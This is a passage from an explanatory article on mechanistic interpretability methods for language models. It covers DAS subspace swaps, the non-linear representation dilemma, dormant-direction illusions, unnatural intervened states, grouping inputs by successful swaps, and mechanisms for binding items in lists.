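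To test whether these tasks share one mechanism, the researchers copied the subspaces from one task to another. If the mechanism is shared, copying from "6+8=" into a question about months should give February, because 14 is two more than 12. At layer 18, this worked about as often as the model answered comparable month questions correctly. Similarly, copying from "six months after August" into an addition prompt should give 14. Copies from month questions gave the expected sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were too large by exactly 100, such as 114. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but copying from them produced different numbers, so the model had not yet converted the sum to a month at this stage.

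The swaps also worked on questions that Llama had answered wrongly. When the researchers copied from these questions into addition prompts, the correct sum appeared in 63% of cases, such as 30 (10 + 20) for "twenty months after October". In those cases, Llama had added correctly but failed to turn the sum into a month.

Probes alone would have been misleading. Earlier work found that Llama represents months and weekdays as points on a circle, which suggests that it might add months by moving around the circle. But at the last token, probes could not reliably detect such a circle for the result until layers 22 to 25, several layers after swaps could already change the answer.

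At layer 18 the researchers found the sum in a different form. The model represents a number *n* as an angle on each of six circles. The angle is 360° × *n* / T, where T is 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 depending on the circle. On the T = 10 circle, 4, 14 and 24 have the same angle, so the angle gives the last digit, while the T = 100 circle separates them. The researchers could also use probes trained to find these angles on addition prompts to steer the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours, although they had to make the angles' signal ten times stronger than normal.

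DAS also helped identify individual neurons involved in addition. For each neuron in the layer 18 feed-forward block, the researchers projected its output onto the subspace DAS had found for the sum, then divided the projection's length by the output's length. The ratio was above 0.4 for only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the block. Setting these to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others in the block to zero reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups, one for each T, and the outputs within a group add up to the correct angle.

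A sum stored as angles needs no separate carry digit, because one circle gives the last digit and larger circles give the rough size. Claude 3.5 Haiku also combined a last digit with a rough total when it added 36 and 59. This may be why DAS finds little trace of a carry in Llama, though the study did not test for one.

### Using the model's own answers as targets

DAS depends on a causal model that researchers write in advance, and its training targets are the answers this model predicts. Muratore and Mathis point out that training uses nothing else from the causal model. They replace the causal model with a "semantic program", which lists the possible answers for each prompt and gives a rule for how a swap should change the answer. Like DAS, their method learns a linear subspace and swaps it, but it takes its targets from the frozen network.

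For a multiple-choice question, the list is the four option letters in order, and the rule is that the base should take on the source's position. Suppose the network gives the second letter in the source a probability of 0.70 and each of the others 0.05. Dividing these by their total of 0.85 gives 0.06, 0.82, 0.06 and 0.06. Training then adjusts the subspace until a swap makes the network spread its probability over the base's own letters in the same proportions, which doesn't require anyone to supply the correct answer.

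On the benchmark, this method did about as well as DAS. For Llama, it averaged 80% on the position variable for both colour and ARC questions, and 52% on the carry digit. On RAVEL, it did worse than DAS for every variable. Some of its higher scores came from more data and longer training, and the two methods performed equally well when Muratore and Mathis gave them the same amount of data and training. How much effort the method saves also depends on the variable. For the carry digit, the list has to contain the sum with and without the carry, so the researcher still has to solve the problem.

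The choice of targets matters most when the model is wrong. Muratore and Mathis trained subspaces on 2,241 ARC questions and then tested swaps between new questions. Gemma 2 2B answered about 80% of the training questions correctly. In 111 of the test pairs, it had answered the source question wrongly. A swap that transfers Gemma's internal value should transfer the wrong answer too.

| Training target | Swaps that transferred Gemma's wrong answer |
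|---|---|
| Gemma's probabilities for all four options | 85.9% |
| Gemma's top answer only | 79.3% |
| The correct answer | 72.1% |

Training on correct answers scored slightly higher on the benchmark's measure than training on Gemma's probabilities (71.5% against 70.0%), but that measure rewards correct answers and excludes the questions that Gemma got wrong. When the model answers wrongly, the correct label describes the value it should have computed, so the model's own answers are the better target for finding the value it did compute.

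## Can the test accept an algorithm the network does not run?

A flexible enough alignment could compute a variable itself instead of finding it in the network, as Arad and colleagues warned about the non-linear variants of DAS. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if nothing limits the alignment and five assumptions hold, a perfect alignment exists between any network and any algorithm for its task.

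### An alignment that contains the answers

DAS rotates a hidden state, swaps some of the rotated numbers and rotates the result back. The general version replaces the rotation with any reversible function φ, which gives every hidden state its own code:

new state = φ⁻¹(code of the base state, with the aligned part taken from the code of the source state)

Consider the digit adder again, with base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 7). Suppose each number in the code identifies the whole input, so the base state is (123, 123) and the source state is (457, 457). The researcher aligns the first number with S = *a* + *b*. This works on ordinary runs because S can be calculated from the input, as 457 gives 4 + 5 = 9.

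The swap produces the code (457, 123). No input has this code, so the researcher can choose which hidden state φ⁻¹ returns for it. To match the prediction of the model that uses S, they can choose a state that makes the later layers output 12. A researcher who prefers T = *b* + *c* can choose a state that makes the same layers output 13. By doing this for every pair of inputs, either researcher gets a perfect IIA from the same network, regardless of how it actually adds.

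The proof follows this idea and needs five assumptions.

| Assumption | Why the proof needs it | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| One could list all possible inputs, even if the list never ended | It leaves enough unused hidden states to choose from | Yes, for text and digital images |
| Different inputs always give different hidden states | Codes can then identify inputs | Almost certainly for untrained transformers, ignoring rounding |
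| At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible answer | There is always a state that gives the predicted answer | Usually, though some language models may be unable to output certain tokens |
| The network has enough layers and neurons for the algorithm's steps | Each variable needs its own place | Yes, for a small algorithm and a large network |
| The network solves the task | Runs without swaps must match the algorithm too | It depends on the network |

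The theorem shows that a perfect alignment exists, but not that training would find it. The alignment in the proof is in effect a table of answers, and building it requires complete knowledge of the network. Sutter and colleagues call it an extreme form of overfitting. They therefore ran experiments to see how close ordinary training would come to a perfect alignment.

### Perfect scores on untrained models

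The experiments replaced DAS's rotation with a reversible neural network. One task, which Geiger and colleagues had used to test DAS, was to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike. With rotations, IIA again fell sharply at the third layer. With the non-linear maps, the causal model that computes whether the objects in each pair match had an IIA close to 100% at every layer. The most complex map also reached an IIA of over 80% on a network with random weights.

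A causal model that copies the first object did not pass, staying at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their reversible network was too small to find the alignment, because the hidden states seem to contain information that identifies the object.

The causal model for indirect object identification has one binary variable for whether the sentence repeats the first name or the second, and uses it to choose the answer. With non-linear maps, untrained Pythia language models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, reached an IIA of 100%.

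These models had random weights and could not do the task. They don't meet the theorem's fifth assumption, so the trained alignment must have supplied the missing ability. An eight-layer map scored close to 100% throughout the largest model's training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. Scores with rotations rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

Originally, the training and test sets contained different sentences but shared many names. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names in the test set, the non-linear map no longer worked on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, it still scored 100%, and a rotation also did reasonably well.

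A useful control is to fit the same kind of alignment to an untrained copy of the network and test both on unfamiliar names, objects or numbers. If only the trained network passes, the alignment relies on something the network learned. Even then, a non-linear map could read a value that the network stores but doesn't use, and convert it into a form that changes the answer. Passing the control therefore doesn't show that the network runs the algorithm.

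### The case for linear alignments

Researchers usually guard against this by allowing only linear alignments, as DAS does. Once the rotation is fixed, the two inputs' hidden states determine the swapped state, so researchers can't choose a convenient state for each pair. Rotations can still overfit, as DAS did on very wide untrained networks, so linear alignments also need the control on untrained networks.

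There is also a theoretical reason to expect linear storage. Saurez and colleagues argue that features read by a linear step keep the same directions in every context. If the step computes w · h and must give the same result in two contexts, their hidden states can differ only in directions at right angles to w.

They also argue that a word's hidden state should show where to find the matching feature. The state for "France" should resemble the states for descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". They tested this in Llama 3 8B by comparing words with descriptions in four datasets, including countries, animals and emotions. In 86% to 98% of attention heads, the word's state was closer to descriptions of the same thing than to descriptions of other things.

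This is good evidence that linear features are common, but it doesn't show that an intermediate sum has to be a linear feature, because feed-forward blocks can read values non-linearly. In the modular division experiment, the linear probe succeeded only in runs where the network had arranged the numbers in a circle. In other runs, the network solved the task without this arrangement.

If a network stores S non-linearly, a rotation will miss it and researchers may reject a correct causal model. Circular codes, such as the angles Llama uses for numbers, don't necessarily cause this problem, because a circle fits inside a flat two-dimensional subspace that DAS can swap as a whole. More complex codes are harder to swap, and Sutter and colleagues cite earlier studies that found non-linear codes in recurrent networks and for grammatical structure.

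They may have seen a similar case themselves. On a task with two equivalent logical formulas, the linear score for one formula rose early in training and then fell in the last two layers, while non-linear maps kept scoring close to 100%. The network may have switched to a non-linear code, but the high non-linear scores are weak evidence for this because non-linear maps often scored above 80% on untrained networks in the same task.

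The dilemma in the paper's title is that simple alignments can miss variables the network uses, while powerful ones can find variables it does not use. The earlier dispute about powerful probes raised the same problem. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear alignments because the scores of these alignments followed the model's ability more closely, but they say that they cannot justify this preference formally. Rotations, which are linear, also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. Researchers can report scores for several kinds of alignment and compare each with its score on an untrained network. To accept a variable that only a non-linear map can find, they need a much higher score on the trained network than on the untrained one, measured on inputs that were not used to fit the map.

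### A swap through a dormant direction

Linear alignments can also mislead. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) give the example of a network that copies its input *x*. Its hidden state is (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second number plus the third. The first number has no effect on the output, and the second would affect it but is always 0, so only the third carries *x* to the output.

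Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. A swap that transfers *x* should change the output from 1 to 5.

| Part swapped | Hidden state afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First number | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second number | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The part along the direction (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Third number | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

A swap along (1, 1, 0) replaces the average of the base's first two numbers with the source's average and leaves the difference between them unchanged. Of these two numbers, only the first differs between the inputs, but the swap moves both by 2. Moving the second number away from 0 changes the output. The swap gives the right answer for every pair of inputs, even though the third number still holds the base's value.

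Makelov and colleagues call the first number causally disconnected and the second dormant. They looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using DAS to find one direction for the position of the repeated name in indirect object identification. They searched inside the feed-forward block of layer 8, which earlier work had found to matter little for this task. A matrix reduces the block's 3,072 internal numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 directions have no effect on the block's output.

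The table compares this direction with one in the residual stream, the hidden state that all the layers add to. The middle column shows how much each swap reduced the correct name's logit lead over the other name. A reduction above 100% means that the other name has the higher logit on average, which is the swap's intended effect.

| Part swapped | Reduction in lead | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
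| Whole feed-forward state | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the feed-forward state | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the feed-forward block, most of the effect depended on a disconnected part of the direction, which cannot influence the output by itself. Swapping the whole block did not help. In the residual stream, removing the disconnected part made little difference, but that comparison is less exact because almost every direction there can affect some later step. Makelov and colleagues therefore counted a direction as disconnected if three attention heads that copy the name don't read it.

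They expect similar directions in many feed-forward blocks that lie between two parts of a network that exchange information. They could find an effective direction even after replacing the block's weights with random ones. In GPT-2 XL, swaps along single directions also changed recalled facts, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. Removing the disconnected part of each direction eliminated these effects. Changing a fact at some layer therefore doesn't show that the model stored it there.

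### The dispute over the illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these results illusions and regard them as facts about how networks respond to changes in distributed representations. They also argue that the check for a disconnected part can reject a direction that everyone accepts.

Their example is the third number in the copying network, which corresponds to the direction (0, 0, 1). This direction splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Using only the second piece raises the output by 0.8 (to 1.8) instead of by 4 (to 5), so only 20% of the effect remains.

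That loss occurs only if the second piece keeps its reduced length. If it is first scaled to length 1, as in an ordinary swap along a direction, the new state is (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5. But the misleading direction (1, 1, 0) also passes after scaling, because its remaining piece points the same way, so the check cannot separate the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the hidden state can exchange their roles.

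The argument about GPT-2 small is stronger. Wu and colleagues point out that an IIA of about 4% is a failure to find the variable, since the model does the task correctly more than 90% of the time. The lead can also shrink by a large fraction without any important change. If a swap lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the lead falls by about half, but the answer stays the same. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, DAS reached an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the feed-forward block, so the two groups agree on the main measurements.

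Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection, noting that several parts of a network often contribute to the same task. A part that removes half of the lead could matter, because three such parts together would change the answer. This is reasonable, but the experiment gives little reason to think a researcher relying on IIA would have accepted the feed-forward direction.

Another weakness of the experiment on facts was that it trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, so each direction only had to make the model return the source's answer for that pair. Wu and colleagues say that such a direction would probably fail on other facts. DAS needs many training examples and separate test examples, which the experiment on names had.

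A high IIA still cannot rule out the problem in principle, because the copying network gets a perfect score with the wrong direction. Even if Wu and colleagues are right that such a direction is part of the network's causal structure, a researcher looking for the source of an error needs to know what happens in ordinary runs. The best controls are to search in the residual stream, test on new examples, and compare the result with swaps of the whole component. A direction is suspect if swapping it alone changes the output but swapping the whole component that contains it has no effect.

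### Hidden states that no input produces

The dormant direction works because the swap creates a state that no input produces. In the copying network, the swap sets the second number to 2, although it is 0 for every input. The proof by Sutter and colleagues also depends on such states.

Ordinary swaps create such states too. Suppose all the natural states lie within a circle of radius 1. Copying the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is about 1.41 from the centre. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that copying single numbers can do this for every shape except a box whose sides line up with the neurons.

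They also measured how far average-difference vectors, SAE reconstructions and Boundless DAS move the hidden states of real language models. In each case, the changed states were further from the natural ones than natural states were from each other. Some published experiments intervene much more strongly, multiplying a feature's value by up to 15.

An unnatural state can be harmless. If later layers use only the sign of a number, changing it from 2 to 5 does not affect the computation, even if 5 never occurs with the rest of that state. But an unnatural state can also make a wrong explanation look right. Grant and colleagues show this with a small network that assigns a state to class A if any of three units is active. Natural states in class A activate the first or second unit, and no natural state activates the third.

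The researchers then shift states from class B towards class A by adding the average difference between the two classes. One state changes from (0, 0, 1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network assigns it to class A. The intervention seems to have worked, but only the third unit is active, so the intervention doesn't show how the network normally recognises class A.

An unnatural state may also have no visible effect until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend their example with a third class, C, and another number that represents the context. The shifted state gives the answer A when this number is below 0.75 and C when it is between 0.75 and 1. Without the intervention, the network would not answer C in that range, so tests that used only values below 0.75 would miss the change.

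One remedy is to add a penalty to DAS training that pulls each swapped state towards the average of natural states that have the intended values. When Grant and colleagues repeated the earlier experiment on Alpaca, a small penalty brought swapped states closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. In an artificial task with ten classes, they trained alignments on one group of classes and tested them on another. Alignments trained with the penalty alone did better than those trained only to produce the right answers, although both had scored over 99% in an earlier test on the full task.

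A network can still treat a state close to the average of natural states differently from the natural states themselves. In the network with three units, the midpoint between the two natural states in class A activates none of the units, so the network does not assign it to class A. Grant and colleagues also warn that a smaller distance only reduces the risk. They recommend reporting how far swapped states are from natural ones and repeating the swaps in different contexts, though no one can test every context. Researchers can also check whether a swap activates units that are inactive in ordinary runs, because a swap that works through such units is poor evidence about ordinary behaviour.

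### Several explanations of one network

Even when every swap succeeds, the explanation may not be unique. According to Sutter and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues (2025) showed that several algorithms can align with the same network and that one algorithm can align with different subspaces of it.

The copying network is a simple example of an algorithm that fits in two places. If h₁, h₂ and h₃ are its three hidden numbers, the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which we can rewrite as:

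output = (h₁ + h₂) − (h₁ − h₂) + h₃

On any ordinary input, this is *x* − *x* + *x*. One explanation is that h₃ carries the input and the first two terms cancel. Another is that h₁ + h₂ carries it and the other two terms cancel. Swapping either h₃ or h₁ + h₂ transfers the source's value, and in both cases replacing everything else with values from another input leaves the output unchanged. Such interventions cannot show which explanation is better.

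Makelov and colleagues prefer explanations that respect the boundaries between a network's components, and they think strong effects that almost exactly cancel are probably uncommon. These are reasonable grounds for choosing an explanation, but they are assumptions about networks rather than results of the swaps.

Other rival algorithms do make different predictions. Sutter and colleagues used a logical task of the form "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", where each letter stands for whether two objects match. The formula "Q and (P or R)" always gives the same answer but has different intermediate steps. With rotations, the second formula scored higher, particularly in later layers, where the first fell to nearly 50%. With their most powerful non-linear maps, both scored close to 100% almost everywhere.

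Researchers should therefore test plausible rivals with the same kind of alignment, the same number of swapped dimensions and the same amount of training. A score of 90% is much better evidence for S if T scores 40% than if T also scores 90%. These comparisons can only rule out rivals that researchers think to test. If two explanations pass every test, researchers should report both, especially if they would suggest different repairs.

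### When the test inputs hide a difference

A causal model can also pass because two input bits always change together in the test data. Suppose a network takes two bits, copies the first to an intermediate unit and then to the output, and ignores the second. The causal model copies the second bit instead, and someone tests it only on (0, 0) and (1, 1). It predicts the right output for both pairs and the right effect of setting the intermediate unit to 0 or 1. But on (1, 0) it predicts 0, while the network outputs 1.

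The model gives the right outputs as long as the two bits are equal, but it is wrong about which bit causes them. Researchers look inside a network partly to predict what it will do on unfamiliar inputs, and this model would give them the wrong prediction.

The same problem could lead to a false diagnosis of the adder. Suppose the network adds *a* and *b* first, but *b* equals *c* in every test input. A causal model that adds *a* and *c* first will then pass every swap. For example, replacing the first sum for base (1, 2, 2) with the one from source (4, 5, 5) gives 9 + 2 = 11 in either order. If the network drops the tens digit of its first sum, we would wrongly place the fault in *a* + *c*. The false model would then predict 13, the correct answer, for (7, 5, 1), but the network outputs 3.

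Testing more inputs cannot fully remove this problem, because a network could follow the causal model on every tested input and do something else on the next one. Researchers therefore need to state the range of inputs an explanation covers, such as "when *b* equals *c*". To justify a wider range, they have to vary the input variables separately, including in combinations that are rare in ordinary data, and keep some of those combinations out of the alignment's training set.

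## On which inputs does an explanation hold?

An IIA of 0.78 can describe two different situations. The alignment may be a little unreliable everywhere, so that any swap has a 22% chance of failing. Or the explanation may hold for some inputs but fail when others are involved. Suppose seven-eighths of the inputs form one group and one-eighth form another, and swaps always succeed within a group and never between groups. IIA is then 49/64 + 1/64, which is also 0.78.

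In the first situation, the researcher needs a cleaner alignment. In the second, the causal model is missing something that separates the two groups. Pîslar and colleagues raise the same problem about a score of 70%, which could come from a mostly correct explanation or a completely misleading one. Li and colleagues got a score of about 0.78 in their logic task, and they interpret it by looking at which pairs of inputs pass.

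### Linking inputs by successful swaps

The method has four steps:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find an alignment for the proposed variable, with DAS or by copying a whole hidden state.
3. Link two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions, and extract groups in which almost every pair is linked.
4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

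If the causal model has several variables, two inputs are linked only if the swaps succeed for every variable. A perfect explanation links every input to every other. The 2020 study of BERT and negation had already searched for groups of inputs that were all linked to each other, but a single failed swap kept an input out. Li and colleagues accept a group if its density, the share of its pairs that are linked, is at least 98%. A group of 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs, so up to 99 can be unlinked.

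Finding the largest such group exactly would take too long, so they build groups greedily. Starting from each of the ten inputs with the most links, they repeatedly add whichever input keeps the density highest, and stop when any addition would lower the density below 0.98. They keep the largest of the ten groups, set its inputs aside and repeat the search on the rest. The inputs left at the end form the last group.

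Density is a stricter measure than IIA because a pair is linked only if both directions succeed. If each direction succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the other, 81% of pairs are linked.

The classifier tests whether the groups reflect a real difference between inputs or just which swaps happened to succeed. It can use properties researchers already know, such as whether part of a formula is true, or SAE features from the network. If it predicts the groups of unseen inputs well, its weights may also suggest what distinguishes the groups.

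### Finding the variable that was missing

In the logic task, GPT-2 small reads six items, *t0* to *t5*, and decides whether "(o1 and o2) or o3" is true. o1 is true when *t2* and *t4* differ, o2 when *t0* and *t5* differ, and o3 when *t1* and *t3* match. Li and colleagues write o4 for "o1 and o2" and o5 for the whole formula.

They deliberately began with a causal model whose only variable was the answer, o5. DAS found o5 almost perfectly at the last token, where the network has finished computing. It also found a weaker match, with an IIA of about 0.78, in layer 7 at an earlier token, position 77.

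A hidden state that carried only o3 would produce nearly this score. After a swap, the network would output "base o4 or source o3", while the causal model predicts "source o4 or source o3". If each of the three comparisons is true half the time, their outputs match on 81% of swaps. A hidden state with no effect on the output would score 53%.

The table works out which inputs would be linked if the hidden state carried only o3.

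| Kind of input | o4 | o3 | Share of inputs | Linked to kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | False | False | 37.5% | 1, 2 |
| 2 | False | True | 37.5% | 1, 2, 4 |
| 3 | True | False | 12.5% | 3, 4 |
| 4 | True | True | 12.5% | 2, 3, 4 |

Kinds 1 and 3, for example, are not linked, because copying from kind 3 into kind 1 leaves the network with o4 and o3 both false, so it outputs "false", but the causal model predicts "true". The largest fully linked group consists of kinds 1 and 2, where o4 is false. The remaining inputs all have o4 true and are linked to each other.

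Li and colleagues found this split in the trained network. The variable o4 was false in one group and true in the other, and swaps succeeded much more often within groups than between them. The first causal model had treated the answer as a single quantity, but the split showed that the model needed o4 as a separate variable.

The order of the tokens supports this reading. If each item and punctuation mark takes one token, position 77 is the comma after *t3*. The network has not yet processed *t4* or *t5* at that point, so it cannot compute o1 or o2.

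For the second pass, the researchers added o4 to the causal model. DAS found it almost perfectly at position 81 in layer 7, and less well at position 78 in layer 5. Position 78 would be *t4*, the first place where the network can compare *t2* with *t4*. They aligned o4 with the weaker match, at position 78 in layer 5, and grouped the inputs again. This time o1 was false throughout the main group, which suggested that o1 was the next missing variable. The finished causal model computes o4 from o1 and o2, and then o5 from o4 and o3.

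The formula "(o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3)" always gives the same answers as "(o1 and o2) or o3", but a network that followed it would never compute o4, which is "o1 and o2", as a separate step. The near-perfect match for o4 is therefore good evidence that the network doesn't follow it. Li and colleagues searched for alignments of o1 to o4 but not of "o1 or o3" and "o2 or o3". Low scores for those two would have strengthened the case.

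An explanation can be false even for the inputs in a dense group. When o4 is false, o5 and o3 are always equal, so the claim that position 77 carries o5 passes every swap even though the hidden state carries only o3. *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same objection using two input bits that always match.

Swaps in the other group provide even less evidence. When o4 is true in both inputs, the answer is "true" before and after the swap, so a hidden state that did nothing would also pass. In the BERT study, each reported group included many pairs for which a swap changed the answer, but Li and colleagues' search does not require a group to contain any.

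### Cities that share a language

This weakness matters more in an experiment on factual recall. Li and colleagues used RAVEL's city prompts to look for a subspace of Llama 3.1 8B that carries a city's language. They trained a variant of DAS to transfer the language from one city to another without changing the continent, country, latitude, longitude or time zone.

IIA was only 14.3% on new pairs of cities, and about 10% of pairs were linked. The method found one dense group made up mostly of English-speaking cities and another of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of around 98%. Swaps among the remaining cities rarely worked. A classifier using SAE features predicted the groups of new cities with 90% accuracy.

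Li and colleagues conclude that the training kept the other attributes unchanged by sacrificing information about language, leaving a subspace that separates a few major languages but loses the finer distinctions. But a swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer at "English", so a subspace with no effect would also pass on swaps within each language. The 98% is therefore no evidence that the subspace encodes language. The groups do show that the failures occur in swaps between cities with different languages, which are the only swaps that test the explanation.

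### Keeping track of which item goes with which

The second language model experiment concerned binding, which means keeping track of which items in a text go together. For instance, a model that reads which food each person loves must later match a name to the right food. Earlier studies, several of them limited to two or three pairs, had concluded that models do this by position. On this account, a model asked about the person in the fourth pair looks up the fourth food.

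In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested this explanation and two others on lists of up to 20 groups of items. One is the lexical mechanism, in which the model uses the name in the question to find the group that contains it. The other is the reflexive mechanism, in which the model fetches a pointer to the answer and then follows it.

The reflexive mechanism solves a problem with questions such as "Who loves tea?" Information in these models moves only to later tokens, so in "Tim loves tea" the hidden state at "Tim" cannot record what Tim loves. But the hidden state at "tea" can hold a pointer back to "Tim", which the model can use to answer a later question about tea.

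The researchers chose base and source inputs for which each mechanism predicts a different answer.

| | Base | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| Second pair | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| Third pair | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| Fourth pair | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

They copied the hidden state at the last token, in a layer just before the model retrieves the answer. If the state carries a position, it now points to the second pair, and the model should answer "jam". If it carries the name Ann, the model should answer "ale", which Ann loves in the base input. If it carries a pointer to "pie", the answer should be "pie", and if it has no effect, the answer should stay "tea".

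With 20 groups, position almost entirely determined Gemma 2 2B's answers at the start and end of the list, but it accounted for only about 20% of them in the middle. Many of the other answers there came from groups close to the expected one, as if the model represented position only roughly. The other two mechanisms made up for this. If the answer came last in its group, the lexical mechanism mattered most, and if the answer came first, the reflexive one did.

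Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In the two models they tested with different list lengths, position became less reliable in the middle of the list as it grew from 3 groups to 20, so studies of very short lists would have missed the problem. Consistent with this, probes could read the position of the first and last groups but confused the middle ones more as lists got longer.

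The answer "pie" was ambiguous because the copied state might have held either a pointer to the word or the word itself. To distinguish the two, the researchers replaced "pie" in the source with "cod", which did not appear in the base. The model did not answer "cod", which is consistent with a pointer that has nothing to point to. It did answer "cod" when they copied the state from one layer later, so the model could name an item that was absent from the base.

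### A causal model with three mechanisms

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined the mechanisms in one causal model. Let P be the position that the copied state carries, L the group containing the name it carries, and R the group containing the answer it points to. The item in group *i* gets the score:

score_i = w_pos × N(*i*; P, σ²) + (w_lex if *i* = L) + (w_ref if *i* = R)

N is a bell curve centred on P, and its width σ depends on where P lies in the list. The researchers fitted the width and the weights to the results of swaps in Gemma 2 2B. They compared the predicted probabilities with the model's actual probabilities on new combinations of P, L and R. A similarity of 1 means the two are identical, and 0 means they don't overlap.

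| Causal model | Answer first in its group | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical mechanism | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive mechanism | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Approximate position only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

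Exact position does worse than giving every group equal probability because it puts all the probability on one group, often the wrong one. Letting the position be approximate raises the average from 0.44 to 0.76, and adding the other two mechanisms raises it to 0.95. These figures compare probabilities averaged over 150 swaps for each combination, so they don't show how well the causal model predicts a single answer.

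Later work supports parts of this account. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) reports separate subspaces for order and for the queried item in attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B. Changing either subspace moved some of the attention to a different answer, and changing both moved most of it. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) studied texts that give several facts about each person and found a grid-like subspace, with one direction for the person's place in the order and another for the type of fact.

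Li and colleagues used the binding task to check whether their method could detect, without being told, that the explanation by position is weak for the middle groups. They gave Gemma 2 2B ten groups, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and tested only that explanation. Only 24% of input pairs were linked. The densely linked set of inputs consisted mainly of questions about the first three groups and the last one, while questions about the fourth to ninth fell outside it.

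A classifier that used only the queried position selected inputs with an IIA of 90% and a density of 81%. One that used SAE features reached an IIA of 98% and a density of 97%, so the network's internal features predicted where the explanation would hold better than position did. However, a stricter classifier can also raise these scores by leaving out more inputs, so a full comparison would need the size of each group. The researchers already knew that the explanation was weak at middle positions, so the experiment confirms that the method can find a known pattern but is weaker evidence that it would find an unknown one.

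### Different causal models for different inputs

When an explanation covers only some inputs, another may cover the rest. Pîslar and colleagues used this principle to develop a way of combining causal models. For GPT-2 small's addition of *a*, *b* and *c*, their combined model assigns each input to one of several simple causal models, such as one that computes *a* + *b* first, one that computes *b* + *c* first or one that keeps a single number separate. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built on this method.

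They had reason to expect a mixture, because the network seemed to be at different stages of the calculation for different inputs. Up to layer 4, DAS could find the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 it could find only their total. Between those layers, *a* + *b* was the best match among the partial sums, but none of them matched on every swap.

To assign inputs to simple causal models, Pîslar and colleagues tested swaps between every pair of the 1,000 inputs for each model. A pair scored 1 if the swap succeeded in both directions, 0.5 if it succeeded in one and 0 if it succeeded in neither. For each causal model, they built a large group of inputs whose average score stayed above a chosen threshold. They assigned the largest group to its causal model and continued the search with the rest.

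Any inputs left over went to a trivial causal model that computes the total in one step. This model passes every swap but doesn't explain the intermediate steps. A higher threshold makes the explanation more accurate but leaves more inputs to the trivial model.

The benefit was clearest on a second task, in which GPT-2 small evaluated formulas with "not", "and" and "or". There were 64 possible inputs. When every swap had to succeed, single causal models covered at most half of them, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When only 80% of swaps had to succeed, every causal model, single or combined, covered all 64 inputs, so that threshold couldn't distinguish between the explanations.

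Some of the extra coverage is expected, because each added causal model is another chance to fit an input. The search also leaves out swaps between inputs in different groups, which excludes about half of all pairs when there are two equal groups. A useful control would be to add a causal model known to be wrong and measure how much the coverage rises.

The search returns a list of inputs for each causal model, but not a rule, such as "when *a* is at most 3", for predicting which model applies to a new input. The classifier in Li and colleagues' fourth step could supply such a rule if the groups of inputs follow a pattern it can learn.

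### Limits of grouping

Both methods need someone to propose a causal model first. In the logic task, the researchers had written the formula themselves, so they could easily recognise that o4 separated the groups. On an unfamiliar task, they would have to work out what the members of a group had in common. SAE features may not help much with this. In the experiment on cities, the descriptions of the most important features gave only weak hints about language, but the pattern was obvious from the cities in each group.

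Li and colleagues also mostly tested causal models with one variable. With several variables, small errors accumulate, because a link requires every swap to succeed. If a causal model has three variables, and each of the six swaps (two per variable) succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, only 53% of pairs are linked. Large dense groups might then be hard to find even when the explanation is nearly right.

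The number of swaps also grows with the square of the number of inputs. The binding experiment used 512 prompts, which takes about 262,000 swaps for one variable at one place in the network. Ten thousand prompts would take 100 million.

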